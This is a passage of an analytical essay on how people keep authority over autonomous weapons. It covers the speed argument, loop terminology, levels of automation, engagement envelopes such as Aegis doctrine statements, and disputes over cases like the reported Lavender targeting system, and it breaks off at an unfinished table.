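# Keeping human authority over weapons without approving each engagement

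## The speed argument and the ways a person can control a weapon

An autonomous weapon can select and attack a target without further human action once a person has switched it on. Armed forces have long owned limited versions. According to Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which calls for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, many countries already used defences that responded automatically to incoming munitions. Since then, sensors and software have improved, and soldiers, officials, lawyers and campaigners have argued over how much of an attack a machine may carry out, and what a person must still do when the machine works faster than the person can think. They mostly argue about the single engagement, which is one use of a weapon against one target, from selecting the target to the weapon's effect.

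### The speed argument

The case for taking people out of the single engagement has four steps.

1. Machines can sense a target and fire at it faster than a person can.
2. If a person must approve each engagement, the weapon has to wait, and the approval adds delay.
3. An opponent whose weapons do not wait will act first.
4. So the approval step must go.

In 2026, a contributor to The Cipher Brief, a national-security news site, described the second step using the "OODA loop", the military's name for the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Software can cut the time for observing and orienting to almost nothing, the contributor wrote, but it cannot shorten the time a person needs to decide, so the person limits the speed of the whole cycle. The contributor was more tentative about the third step, writing that opponents "may not accept the same ceiling". The contributor supported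 the fourth step only for certain decisions in certain settings, starting with computer networks, where a mistake is less likely to kill anyone.

Officials have made similar arguments. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) quotes General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of the command that defends North American airspace, who told senators in 2020 that the military had to move away from systems that wait for a human if it was to decide "at the speed of relevance". He still wanted people to make the decisions that they should make for ethical reasons. In 2024 Craig Martell, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said he no longer thought it possible to have a human in the loop for every autonomous decision. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, gave Pirate Wires the example of Golden Dome, a proposed American missile shield partly in orbit. A defender would have 90 seconds to see, target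 and shoot a missile, and Michael thinks stationing people in space to do that is impractical.

Some opponents of faster targeting share the first premise. In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Oliverio (2026) reported on a September hearing in Washington where critics treated the mismatch in speed as the danger.

The fourth step does not follow from the third, or at least does not mean what people often take it to mean. If machines are faster, approval takes time and the opponent will not wait, then requiring a person to approve each engagement puts their side at a disadvantage. That does not show that people must give up authority over the weapon, unless approving each engagement is the only way to have it. The reply examined here is that a person can also have authority by setting limits beforehand, holding a veto, watching the system and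 being able to stop it, or giving it orders that state a purpose.

Two groups oppose that reply. Some hold that a person must approve every attack, however long the delay. Others hold that a person supervising a weapon that acts at machine speed has control in name only, because they have the authority to intervene but not the time, information or attention to use it. Many in this second group call instead for "meaningful human control", though people disagree about what that standard requires.

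### The steps of an engagement

When four anti-ship missiles approach a warship, the crew and their equipment go through six steps between the first radar echo and the end of the fight. A person can take part in any of these steps.

| Step | What happens on the ship | What a person can do |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | The radar picks up an echo | Choose where to search and how faint an echo counts |
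| Track | The computer joins successive echoes into a path with a speed and heading | Discard a false track or call for a second sensor |
| Identify | The computer compares the track with a target profile | Check it against radio calls, flight schedules or reports from other ships |
| Decide | Someone or something commits a weapon to that track | Approve, refuse, or let the system proceed |
| Fire | The launcher releases an interceptor | Hold fire or, with some weapons, abort the interceptor in flight |
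| Assess | The sensors show whether the missile is still coming | Order a second shot, or stop the system if it hit the wrong thing |

A target profile is the sensor signature, such as shape, heat, speed or radar return, that a weapon is set to treat as a target. Somebody chose that signature, possibly years earlier and far from the sea. Before the first step, people also decide which mode the system runs in, and after the last step they review what it did and change the settings.

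A hypothetical example shows why the speed argument focuses on the "decide" step. Suppose four missiles flying at 300 metres per second first appear 24 kilometres away, so they arrive in 80 seconds. Tracking and identifying them takes 15 seconds, and the interceptors must launch at least 15 seconds before impact. That leaves 50 seconds for decisions, or about 12 for each missile if one officer approves each engagement in turn. If the missiles fly twice as fast and the other steps take the same time, they arrive in 40 seconds and the officer has 10 seconds to decide, or 2.5 for each missile. Halving the flight time cuts the time for deciding by four-fifths because the other steps still need 30 seconds.

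The table also shows how much can happen before anyone is asked to approve anything. War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* covers software that fuses intelligence and proposes targets. One such system, Maven, helped to generate and rank targets in the 2026 war between the United States and Iran. An officer who approves a strike from such a list is at the "decide" step, but software has already done much of the identifying. ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* features Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the office that rewrote the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, and it presents generals who trust their dashboards too much as a larger risk than killer drones.

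### In, on and out of the loop

The commonest vocabulary for all this sorts weapons by where the person stands in relation to a "loop", the cycle from sensing to firing. Human Rights Watch gave the definitions that most later writers repeat:

- **Human in the loop:** the weapon can select targets and deliver force only with a human command.
- **Human on the loop:** the weapon can select targets and deliver force while a human operator oversees it and can override it.
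- **Human out of the loop:** the weapon can select targets and deliver force without any human input or interaction.

The organisation borrowed the terms and presented them as a division already in common use. DiNapoli finds that a 1965 review of artificial intelligence for NASA divided control systems into those with "a human in the loop" and those without. The middle category came later. Computerwoche, a German computing magazine, quoted a forecast from the U.S. Air Force's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* (2009) that people would increasingly be "on the loop", monitoring how machines carried out certain decisions.

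DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, wants the Pentagon to drop the "loop" vocabulary. His best objection is that whether a person is in or on the loop depends on where one draws it. A driver who uses adaptive cruise control is in the loop if it includes steering and switching the system on, but on the loop if it covers only the distance to the car in front. Similarly, a captain who switches a ship's defences to automatic seems to be in the loop, because no interceptor would launch without that decision. If the loop covers only one missile, the same captain is on it, or out of it if nobody is watching. The labels are usable only if one defines the loop first, and the natural choice for this dispute is one engagement. In the loop then means that a person must approve each engagement, on the loop means that a person watches and can stop it, and out of the loop means that no person can intervene after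 activation.

American policy uses its own terms. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09, defines them by who selects the target.

A *semi-autonomous* weapon system engages only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The system may still find and identify possible targets, rank them, time the shot, and steer the missile. A specific group is, for example, one particular formation of enemy tanks. An operator who names only a class, such as a model of tank, has not selected a target under this definition.

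Once activated, an *autonomous* weapon system can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. An *operator-supervised* autonomous weapon system is one designed so that operators can end engagements before unacceptable damage occurs, including when the weapon malfunctions.

The two vocabularies nearly match, but they use "autonomous" differently, which causes a good deal of confusion. The American term includes both supervised and unsupervised weapons, as Human Rights Watch (2013) noted in a briefing paper on an earlier version of the directive. Human Rights Watch's own term, "fully autonomous", covers weapons with no human on the loop and those whose supervision is so limited that the human might as well be absent. If the ship's defences are on automatic and an alert officer is at the stop switch, the Pentagon would call them an autonomous weapon, while Human Rights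 Watch would call them a human-on-the-loop weapon and would count them as fully autonomous too only if the officer could do very little. Because the Pentagon's test concerns the machine's design and Human Rights Watch's concerns the quality of supervision, two people can agree on every fact about a weapon and still disagree about whether it is "autonomous". The dispute continues, and in July Tan (2026) complained in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what the term means.

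### A finer scale

Engineers had a more detailed scheme decades before the campaign against killer robots. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) examines how people operate underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance, and sets out ten levels of automation. In the condensed wording that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000, the levels are roughly as follows.

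| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the human does it all |
| 2–4 | Offers all the options, then a few, then one |
| **5** | **Acts if the human approves** |
| **6** | **Acts unless the human vetoes within a limited time** |
| 7–9 | Acts, then informs the human: always, if asked, or if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the human |

Most of the dispute about speed is over the choice between levels 5 and 6, which laboratory researchers call management by consent and management by exception. The two can look almost identical on a screen, with a proposed target, a clock and a button. But if the officer is distracted, overloaded or unsure and does nothing, the interceptor stays in its tube at level 5 and launches at level 6.

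But a single number for a whole system doesn't show that its functions can be automated to different degrees. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens separated four stages (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out) and let each have its own level. The ship's radar may track targets at level 10 while its launcher waits for a person's approval at level 5.

### Four options for one ship

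The captain with four missiles inbound could approve each shot. The alternatives differ in when the captain's judgement enters.

The first is an *engagement envelope*, a set of limits, fixed before activation, on what the system may attack, where, when, how often and under which conditions. The captain might allow it to fire for the next twenty minutes only at objects that approach from the north, below a certain height and above a certain speed. Within those limits it fires without further approval. War on the Rocks describes automated air defences as completing engagements alone within a narrow envelope that a human set in advance. A similar U.S. Department of Defense design rule requires a system to break off an engagement or go back to the operator if it cannot finish within the time, area and other limits its commander intended.

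The captain can instead keep a *veto*. The system announces that it will engage track three in eight seconds, and does so unless someone forbids it. This arrangement, whether with a subordinate or a system, is called command by negation. It saves time because the officer no longer has to confirm the obvious missiles and can use the available seconds on the one track that looks odd. The benefit depends on the veto window, the time between the moment a person can first see what the system is about to do and the last moment someone can stop it.

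*Monitoring* is less demanding because nobody reviews individual shots. An officer watches the system as a whole and shuts it down if it begins to make errors. The officer may well be too late to prevent the first wrong shot but in time to prevent the fifth. The most important measure is the halt delay, which is the time from the first sign of error until the system stops firing. The National Research Council's *Research Needs for Human Factors* (1983) described the spread of jobs like this, which combine "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do".

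The last option applies *mission command* to machines. Under this practice, a commander states the purpose and limits of a task and leaves the method to the subordinate. The captain would tell the system to protect the supply ship astern, keep enough interceptors for a second raid and send nothing towards the airliner route. The system would then work out which missile to engage, with what, and in which order. An order of this sort includes the purpose of the action as well as the limits an envelope would set, so the captain relies on the machine to interpret that purpose when events depart from the plan.

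A navy can combine these methods. The same ship might let a weapon fire within preset limits at fast, low objects, give an operator a veto over engagements with slower ones, and have a watch officer supervise both.

### Missiles, vehicles and people

Defending a ship against a missile is the easiest case for all four options. The missile carries nobody, and its speed and course distinguish it from most other things in the sky. The attacker determines how long the defenders have to respond, and the crew could die if they wait too long. An attack on a truck or a group of people differs in nearly all these respects. A truck looks much the same whether it carries shells or bread, fighters can't be told from civilians by their speed, and the attacking side can often wait, though it may lose the target.

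American rules follow this distinction. The U.S. Department of Defense exempts operator-supervised weapons from its special senior-level review if they select and engage equipment and defend bases or crewed platforms against time-critical or saturation attacks. Advocates of tighter rules also allow for the distinction. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) recommends that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement, with waivers for commanders and exclusions for time-critical defence.

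The argument for automating defensive weapons is hard to confine to defence. Michael told SecurityWeek that when he raised a Chinese hypersonic missile and then a drone swarm in the Pentagon's negotiations with the AI company Anthropic, the company offered an exception for each. He concluded that exceptions would not work, because he could not foresee twenty years of uses, and asked for permission covering all lawful ones. Anthropic answered that today's leading AI systems were not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons. Michael's hypersonic missile example makes a strong case for automating missile defence, but it is little help in judging weapons such as the Ukrainian drones described in Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*. By their developer's account, those drones hunted and killed Russian soldiers in 2026 with no link to an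 operator.

Some cases fall in between. A crewed aircraft that flies straight at the ship and does not answer the radio gives the captain about as little time as a slow missile would, but it has people on board.

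## The view that a person must approve every attack

People who hold this view mostly accept that approval takes time, but they think the delay is worthwhile because a person should consider each decision to kill before a weapon carries it out. The UN Secretary-General and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) put this in moral terms in a joint appeal quoted in Savage Minds' *Autonomous Weapons and Killer Robots*. They warned that the world was close to crossing a "moral red line", by which they meant machines that target people autonomously. The ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) calls for a ban on such weapons. This is narrower than requiring approval of every attack, since the ban would not cover missile defence.

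One argument for requiring a person to approve every attack is that it could prevent mistakes. Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's arms and conduct of hostilities division, points out that after someone activates a weapon, a combatant may surrender or be wounded, and civilians may walk into the area. A person who looks at the target just before the attack has a chance of noticing these changes, unlike someone who set the weapon's limits an hour earlier.

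That argument would weaken if machines became better than people at noticing such things. Shany (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, therefore makes a case against autonomous weapons that would hold even if they followed the rules of war better than soldiers do. The case is that people can act in ways that a machine built to obey can't. Roth, a former head of Human Rights Watch, gives a fitting example in *AI weapons systems are already here*. During the Tahrir Square uprising, the Egyptian army made clear that it would not fire on protesters, and President Mubarak fell. Roth thinks Mubarak might have stayed in power if he had had killer robots.

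Heller (2023) objects that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an idealised soldier, who sees the world accurately and understands it rationally. He also thinks that critics treat a weapon as if it "decides" to kill the way a person does. *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025) replies that the case against autonomous weapons doesn't depend on machines deciding as people do, because the concern is that a machine takes over a role that used to rest on human judgement. This answers Heller's point about deciding, but not his point about soldiers. If real soldiers often judge badly, the reason to keep them in the role must be something other than accuracy, such as their ability to refuse an order or to answer for what they did.

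### What counts as approval

Approval can mean very little. ICIP's *Losing control of our humanity* warns that "human control" might amount to pressing a button to start an attack. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who campaigns for limits on these weapons, adapted research on how people supervise machines to define five levels of human control in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018).

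| Level | Arrangement | Sharkey's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack | The ideal |
| 2 | A program lists targets and a person chooses which to attack | Acceptable if the person really deliberates |
| 3 | A program selects a target and a person must approve it | Unacceptable |
| 4 | A program selects a target and a person has limited time to veto it | Unacceptable |
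| 5 | A program selects a target and attacks without a person | Unacceptable |

Sharkey wants the person approving an attack to have worked out independently that the target is lawful. He rejects the arrangement most people mean by "a human in the loop", in which the machine proposes a target and a person says yes.

His reasons come from psychology. People have a fast, automatic way of reasoning and a slow, deliberate one, and stress or hurry disrupts the slow one. Fast reasoning jumps to one answer and suppresses doubt. It also invents a story to fit whatever is in view, so people loading rakes onto a truck seem to be loading rifles. And it overlooks what isn't in view, so a man firing a rifle looks hostile until someone looks around and sees the wolf hunting his goats.

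Sharkey argues that when a program presents a single target, the operator tends to accept it and stop looking for evidence against it, which is known as automation bias. He cites an experiment with a simulated interface for Tomahawk missiles, in which operators became less accurate when the computer's recommendation was wrong (discussed later in the section on whether supervisors notice errors). This is evidence of a real danger when the computer errs, but whether approval does worse overall also depends on how often it errs.

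He thinks a short time to veto makes the bias worse because it leaves no time for doubt. It also reverses the legal presumption that people are protected as civilians unless there is reason to think otherwise, because under a veto the attack goes ahead unless someone finds a reason to stop it.

Sharkey ends with five conditions. The commander or operator must know the situation in the target area at the time of the attack, be able to notice changes since it was planned, be actively thinking about the attack, have time to weigh the target and the likely harm, and have a fast way to call the attack off. An officer on the warship described earlier, with about 12 seconds for each incoming missile, could hardly meet these conditions. They also apply to Sharkey's second level, where he warns that a ranked list encourages people to take whatever is at the top.

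### A Ranger's mistake

*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) is a defence of human judgement by an officer who approved a mistaken attack. In August 2009, Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. His snipers reported seeing movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, and they fired at the wrong place. A bullet wounded one Ranger, and another nearly lost his eyesight to a ricochet. Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it.

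Ramos concludes that people should make such decisions, using information from machines. He writes that software combining the sensor feeds and flagging contradictions might have changed the outcome that day. But a child crouched by a road in a war zone may be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and soldiers use context and behaviour to tell which, while software compares pixels with patterns it has learned. Ramos doesn't think more data or computing power will close this gap.

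Ramos's own story is awkward evidence for that conclusion. All his information pointed the same way, and a trained officer with air support and good communications still judged wrongly. The story is better evidence about responsibility, because everyone knew immediately whose decision it had been. Ramos supports his claim about what AI will never manage with examples rather than tests, and he limits it to close combat on the ground. He allows that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean or in structured airspace, where there is little to confuse with a target.

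### Approval by default, with exceptions

Amoroso and Tamburrini, two Italian scholars from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which Sharkey chaired, have turned that kind of allowance into a set of rules. Their paper, *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, starts from the person's role, which is to catch failures before the weapon hits civilians, be someone a court can hold responsible, and ensure that a moral agent makes the decisions about people's lives.

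By default, they propose, a person must choose the target, either unaided or from options that a program suggests. States could agree internationally on exceptions, each written as an if-then rule. The "if" part would describe what the weapon is for, where it will operate and how it works, and the "then" part would fix the human role. They suggest that such rules could allow the following:

- **Approving a machine's choice** where planners have already selected a known military objective and the operator only has to confirm that nothing has changed. The same could apply to attacks on people or crewed vehicles in places without civilians, such as deserts or the high seas, because someone could still check whether anyone had surrendered.
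- **Supervising with the power to override** where the system is purely defensive. Their examples are the American Phalanx gun, Israel's Iron Dome and Germany's MANTIS, when these shoot at incoming shells and rockets. The two scholars later narrowed this exception to defences that attack only objects.

Weapons that can loiter over an area, learn or operate in a swarm are harder to predict, which is a reason to require human approval of each attack by default. This view rules out attacks with no human involvement after activation, unless the limits on place and time are so tight that each targeting decision can still be traced to a person.

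In *Filling the Empty Box*, Amoroso and Tamburrini argue against a single rule for all weapons. A strict rule would treat a system that shoots down rockets the same as one that hunts for targets in a town. If the rule were loose, a commander's planning would count as control even if the weapon then circled for hours while conditions below it changed.

The Brimstone, a British missile, shows how Amoroso and Tamburrini's default works in practice. In one mode it searches for targets inside a "kill box" that an operator has marked out. Amoroso and Tamburrini call this a borderline case, but they would not grant an exception, because the missile selects the target rather than the operator. An early version had only this mode, which did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan. In 2007 the Royal Air Force urgently asked for laser guidance so that a person could pick the target. It therefore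 judged human selection workable in that war, though a short delay there was less dangerous than it would be for a ship under missile attack.

The graded model accommodates much of the speed argument. On the warship, it would let interceptors launch without approval while an officer watched and could override them. In a footnote, Amoroso and Tamburrini go further and admit that some attacks may require a split-second response that no person can follow. They suggest special rules for these, including displays that colour each incoming object by the system's confidence in its identification. If the officer has 2.5 seconds for each missile, such a display may help the officer notice that something is wrong with the system, but probably not in time to save the first target attacked by mistake.

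These defenders of approval therefore waive the requirement where the speed argument is strongest, and keep it for attacks whose timing the attacker can usually choose. Their exceptions would also depend on a treaty that does not exist.

### Twenty seconds per target

The view faces a harder problem when people approve every target but their approval means little. The best-known allegations of this concern Gaza. In 2024 the magazine +972 published accounts by anonymous Israeli officers of an AI system called Lavender, which marked people as suspected militants. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) reviews the magazine's reports. One source said staff often served only as a "rubber stamp" and spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, to make sure the person was male. According to the reports,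 the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. An officer quoted by Roth said he handled dozens of targets a day this way and had "zero added-value as a human".

The Israeli military denied this account in an April 2024 statement, saying that it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that its analysts had to examine each target independently. The figures of 20 seconds and 10% come from anonymous officers. Amoroso and colleagues' conclusion that the practice broke the legal duty to take precautions in attack therefore depends on the accuracy of those officers' accounts.

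Some writers have drawn conclusions that these figures don't support. In *수학적 살인* ("Mathematical Killing"), the Korean columnist 이 (Lee) multiplies the 10% by the 37,000 people whom Lavender reportedly marked and writes that 3,700 people were programmed to die for no reason. If both figures are right, the system wrongly marked about 3,700 people, but the figures don't show how many of them Israeli forces attacked.

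If the officers described the practice correctly, a person was still in the loop. Lavender proposed names, people approved them, and other people carried out the strikes. Officers spent 20 seconds on each target because commanders expected them to keep up with the machine's output, not because the enemy was moving fast. Amoroso and colleagues call this an induced scarcity of time. Automation had reportedly raised output from 50 targets a year to 100 a day. One source compared the work to a factory and said that superiors judged staff by how many targets they generated.

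Officers may also hesitate to override the system because they will probably take the blame if they turn out to be wrong, whereas they can blame the software if they accept a bad recommendation.

The allegations also show the limits of requiring a fixed minimum time for each approval. The five-second minimum that Americans for Responsible Innovation recommends would rule out the fastest approvals, but it would still allow the alleged 20-second ones.

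Sharkey had already rejected having a person approve targets that a program selects. These allegations therefore count mainly against a looser version of the view, in which a person's signature is enough.

### The Iran war and the school at Minab

The 2026 Iran war, in which American forces used the Maven targeting software, raised the same worry on a larger scale, and less is public about how people reviewed the targets. News outlets reported about a thousand targets in the campaign's first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds on average. That average does not show how long anyone spent on a target, because planners may have chosen many of the targets long before the war and several teams can review different targets at once.

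Writers have also connected AI with the deadly strike on a school in the Iranian town of Minab. A news story in March described a school strike in Iran as casting a shadow over the Pentagon's plans for AI targeting, and Oliverio links to that story in her report on the September hearing. Lee ends a column about autonomous killing by describing a Tomahawk missile flying towards some 170 children, apparently at Minab. Mentioning the strike alongside AI is not evidence that software selected the school. Showing that would require records of a program putting the building on a list, misidentifying it in an image, or ranking it so highly that staff skipped a check. An outdated map or a person's mistake could have led to the same strike. Maven was used elsewhere in the campaign, so AI could have had a role at Minab, but that use does not prove it did.

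If Lee is right that the weapon was a Tomahawk, people were involved in the strike, because a Tomahawk needs a target before launch. The strike would then be a case of human approval failing to protect civilians, whether or not AI contributed to the mistake.

At the 16 September hearing of the House of Representatives' Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, said that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". She doubted that a person supervising several AI systems could recognise a wrong recommendation and step in before it did harm. She said AI had cut the time for some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes. Her testimony was about checking machine recommendations in general and does not establish what happened in Iran.

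### Slowing down

Defenders of approval reply that if an army's officers can't examine its targets, the army is approving too many too quickly, and should approve fewer or take longer. They argue that removing the officers would make the problem worse, because even a hurried reviewer sometimes catches a mistake.

Amoroso and colleagues argue that law and ethics require states to resist the drive for speed. They recommend displays that slow people down before high-stakes decisions, a clear division of responsibility along the chain of command, and training that makes officers sceptical of the software's output. They also doubt that faster software saves as much time as its supporters expect. A nuclear missile usually takes less than 30 minutes to arrive, and a system that detects the launch sooner may not give leaders longer to think. A false alarm could start a nuclear war, so someone has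 to check the detection, and the check may use up the time the system saved.

The time needed for slower review is easier to estimate for a list of suspects. Lavender reportedly marked 37,000 people. Reviewing all of them at 20 seconds each would take about 206 hours. At ten minutes each, it would take roughly 6,200 hours, or about a month for 20 officers working ten hours a day. Ten minutes might still be too short to meet Sharkey's conditions, and some targets would move in the meantime. But an army could carry out these longer reviews if its commanders were willing to attack fewer people in the first weeks.

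Unlike the warship's crew, some armies can choose to slow down, but they may refuse if they expect their opponents not to. This is one reason defenders of human approval want an international rule. According to Roth, 128 governments met in Geneva in early September to approve a report that could become the basis of a treaty, and lawyers for the United States and Russia weakened its provision that people must review AI-developed targets before a strike.

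## The view that limits set in advance keep people in authority

An officer with 2.5 seconds for each missile can't examine a target, but may have had all afternoon to decide what the ship should shoot at. Defenders of preset limits therefore argue that when a crew sets careful limits and lets a weapon fire within them, people still exercise judgement, but do so earlier. Whether they are right depends largely on the engagement envelope and on how the software uses it when nobody is approving shots.

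### Writing and enforcing an envelope

Suppose the captain of the warship described earlier expects a missile attack and wants the defences to fire without approval for each engagement. The crew has to settle six things. The entries here are invented.

| Limit | What the crew might enter | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| Target profile | Faster than 250 metres per second, lower than 100 metres, heading for the ship | Ignores a track that fails any of the three tests |
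| Area | Within 20 kilometres to the north, except a helicopter route | Holds fire outside the area and along the route |
| Duration | 20 minutes | Goes back to asking for approval when the time runs out |
| Number of engagements | Eight | Stops after the eighth and alerts the officer |
| Uncertain tracks | Ask a person if two sensors disagree | Shows the officer the track and holds fire |
| Abort or return to a person | A radar fault, or a reply from a friendly transponder | Breaks off if it still can and hands over control |

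Each time the radar updates a track, the software repeats the tests and launches an interceptor only if the track passes all of them. A sea-skimming missile from the north passes, while an airliner fails on height and a helicopter fails on speed. A crewed jet flying low and fast towards the ship also passes, because this profile doesn't test for a pilot.

That weakness is hard to remove. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, lists the features a target profile can use, including heat, weight, speed, electromagnetic signals and images. It warns that these features are not enough by themselves. People and objects can gain or lose legal protection within moments as their behaviour or use changes, while their signature may stay the same. Crews can add a list of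 places the weapon must not strike, such as schools and hospitals, and a fail-safe that makes it stop, destroy itself or fly to a set area if it malfunctions or leaves its boundaries.

Some limits are physical and need no software. Wood (2026), who defends preset limits on philosophical grounds, points out that a weapon carrying one grenade can't bring down a large building, and one with a range of five miles won't attack a city fifty miles away. Users can also set how confident the software must be before the weapon fires, or require several kinds of sensor to agree. A weapon that requires agreement can miss real targets. For example, a tank crossing soft ground may barely shake it, so a weapon that requires a seismic reading will let the tank pass.

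### Aegis and its doctrine statements

The US Navy's Aegis system, which connects a warship's radar, computers and missile launchers, has worked on roughly this principle for decades. Its crews enter "doctrine statements", if-then rules that the computer applies to the objects it is tracking. The "if" part lists features such as identity, speed, height, range and heading. The "then" part names an action, which can range from alerting an operator to launching a missile. A crew can prepare statements for different waters and threats, and switch each one on or off.

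How much the computer does with a matching track depends on the mode. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a US Navy specification for the manuals that accompany a ship's combat system, covers manual, semi-automatic and automatic operation. The manuals should include each weapon's reaction times and non-firing zones, and material that helps a crew develop its ship's doctrine. Accounts of Aegis differ on the names and number of its settings, but the range is similar. At the manual end, an operator assigns a weapon to a track and orders the shot. In between, the computer ranks the threats and prepares an engagement, and an operator commits the weapon. At the automatic end, the computer engages tracks that match an active statement, and the crew can still intervene.

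The captain decides which statements to activate, and can delegate this to the tactical action officer, who directs the fight from the ship's combat centre. FAS's *Weapon Posture 1*, a US Navy training slide that isn't specific to Aegis, describes a similar arrangement in which a fire-control system can track and engage automatically "at command discretion". Even in that posture, operators must take further steps before any gun or missile can fire. Aegis has still had accidents, which the section on the record of air defence examines.

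Commanders set comparable limits for human gun crews long before they set them for computers. Under *weapons hold*, a crew may fire only in self-defence or on a direct order. Under *weapons tight*, it may fire only at aircraft it has identified as hostile, and under *weapons free*, at any aircraft it has not identified as friendly. Moving from tight to free mainly changes whether the crew may fire at an unidentified aircraft. Even under weapons free, the crew can hold fire if it sees that the aircraft is trailing smoke and looking for somewhere to land. A computer following a doctrine statement will hold fire in that case only if somebody thought of the exception beforehand.

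### Judgement moved earlier

Defenders of preset limits think that critics who focus on the last few seconds overlook most of the decisions in an attack. Merel Ekelhof, whose work Boulanin and colleagues draw on, describes targeting as a long cycle in which many people share control, including those who plan the mission. The Dutch government has made a similar argument at the United Nations, where it spoke of people in a "wider loop". People choose the objective, the weapon, the place and the time, even if nobody is in the narrow loop of selecting a target and firing.

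People already set the limits in advance for attacks on fixed targets. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, describes the process in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019). A team picks the target days or weeks ahead, and a senior official authorises it after consulting lawyers. The pilot's main job is then to get the bomb to the release point, under stress and with little time to reconsider. Cummings thinks the most meaningful control probably comes at the final approval of the target, and that a Tomahawk missile can replace the pilot without weakening that control.

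One of her cases also shows how judgement made in advance can fail. In May 1999, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three journalists. The planners had meant to hit a warehouse about 500 yards away, but their maps were faulty and the target's reviewers didn't catch the mistake. They had plenty of time, and the guided bomb hit where it was aimed. As Cummings says, it was at least clear who was accountable.

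Wood extends the argument to weapons that nobody can supervise or recall. He borrows a distinction between the "policy loop", in which people define the rules, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out, and holds that control depends on the first. He compares this to a smart thermostat, which makes every adjustment by itself and has no understanding of its owner's reasons, yet the owner controls the temperature. Wood calls a weapon "will-extending" if its users understand it well enough to foresee what it will do and to set suitable limits on it. His main example of a contrasting "will-offloading" system is software that recommends targets to people who then defer to it. By this standard, an officer who approves every name on a computer's list can have less control than one who releases an unsupervised anti-tank weapon over a well-chosen field. This contradicts the usual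 view that having a person in the loop always gives more control than having nobody in it.

A weapon can be under control in Wood's sense and still hit the wrong thing. His anti-tank weapon can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer, so its users should keep it away from building sites and farms, or release it at night when farmers are indoors. If it destroys a bulldozer anyway, Wood says it was still under control, because the users knew this could happen. He even counts firing blindly into the air as control, though of a negligent and criminal kind. This is a reasonable account of who is responsible, but it doesn't protect the bulldozer's driver, and most people who ask whether a weapon is under control want to know whether it will hit the wrong thing. Wood also assumes that users act in good faith, and he excludes weapons that keep learning after release.

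Boulanin and colleagues go further, arguing that users must have "reasonable certainty" about the weapon's effects in the place where they use it and must exercise judgement over each specific attack. They say earlier human involvement can't replace control measures at the point of use. An engineer who chose a radar signature ten years ago therefore contributes to human control, but the commander still has to decide whether that signature is safe to rely on at the time and place of the attack.

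Rules on human control over a weapon can also provide for someone to stop it. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) distinguishes control by design from "finger on the button" control, in which a person terminates an engagement, and treats the latter mainly as a last resort in an emergency. Defenders of preset limits disagree about whether a weapon also needs a person able to stop it.

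### How tight the limits should be

Boulanin and colleagues sort the available controls into three groups. The first covers the weapon's targets, range, running time, munitions and fail-safes. The second covers the surroundings, for example by warning civilian ships out of an area or fencing off land. The third covers the people using the weapon, who need training, an understanding of what is happening, and a way to intervene. When one group of controls is weak, the others have to be stricter. A crew facing many missiles can't supervise each shot well, so the weapon's settings and the surrounding area need tighter limits. The same applies if an enemy may jam the radio link.

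According to the study, limits on a weapon and its surroundings are probably not enough when the targets are people, who may surrender after the weapon is activated. Every such attack is likely to need greater human involvement while it is under way. For attacks on equipment, the study suggests that users might do without a supervisor in some narrow circumstances, if the other controls make it sufficiently certain that civilians are safe.

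The ICRC turned similar ideas into recommendations in 2021. It called for bans on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects users can't sufficiently predict. For other autonomous weapons, it recommended restricting targets to objects that are military by nature, and limiting the duration, area and scale of use so that a person can judge the specific attack. It also wanted to keep these weapons away from civilians, and to require human supervision so that people can intervene and deactivate them in time. The ICRC therefore accepts limits set in advance as part of human control, but wants a supervisor as well.

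In *Taming Killer Robots* (2019), Cook, a US Air Force lawyer, proposes a test in which reviewers consider how long a weapon can go between losing direct human control and striking, where it can strike, and how much discernment it uses before it does. A weapon that does badly on one or two of these must do well on the rest to make up for it.

| Weapon | Time | Geography | Discernment | Cook's verdict |
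|---|---|---|---|---|
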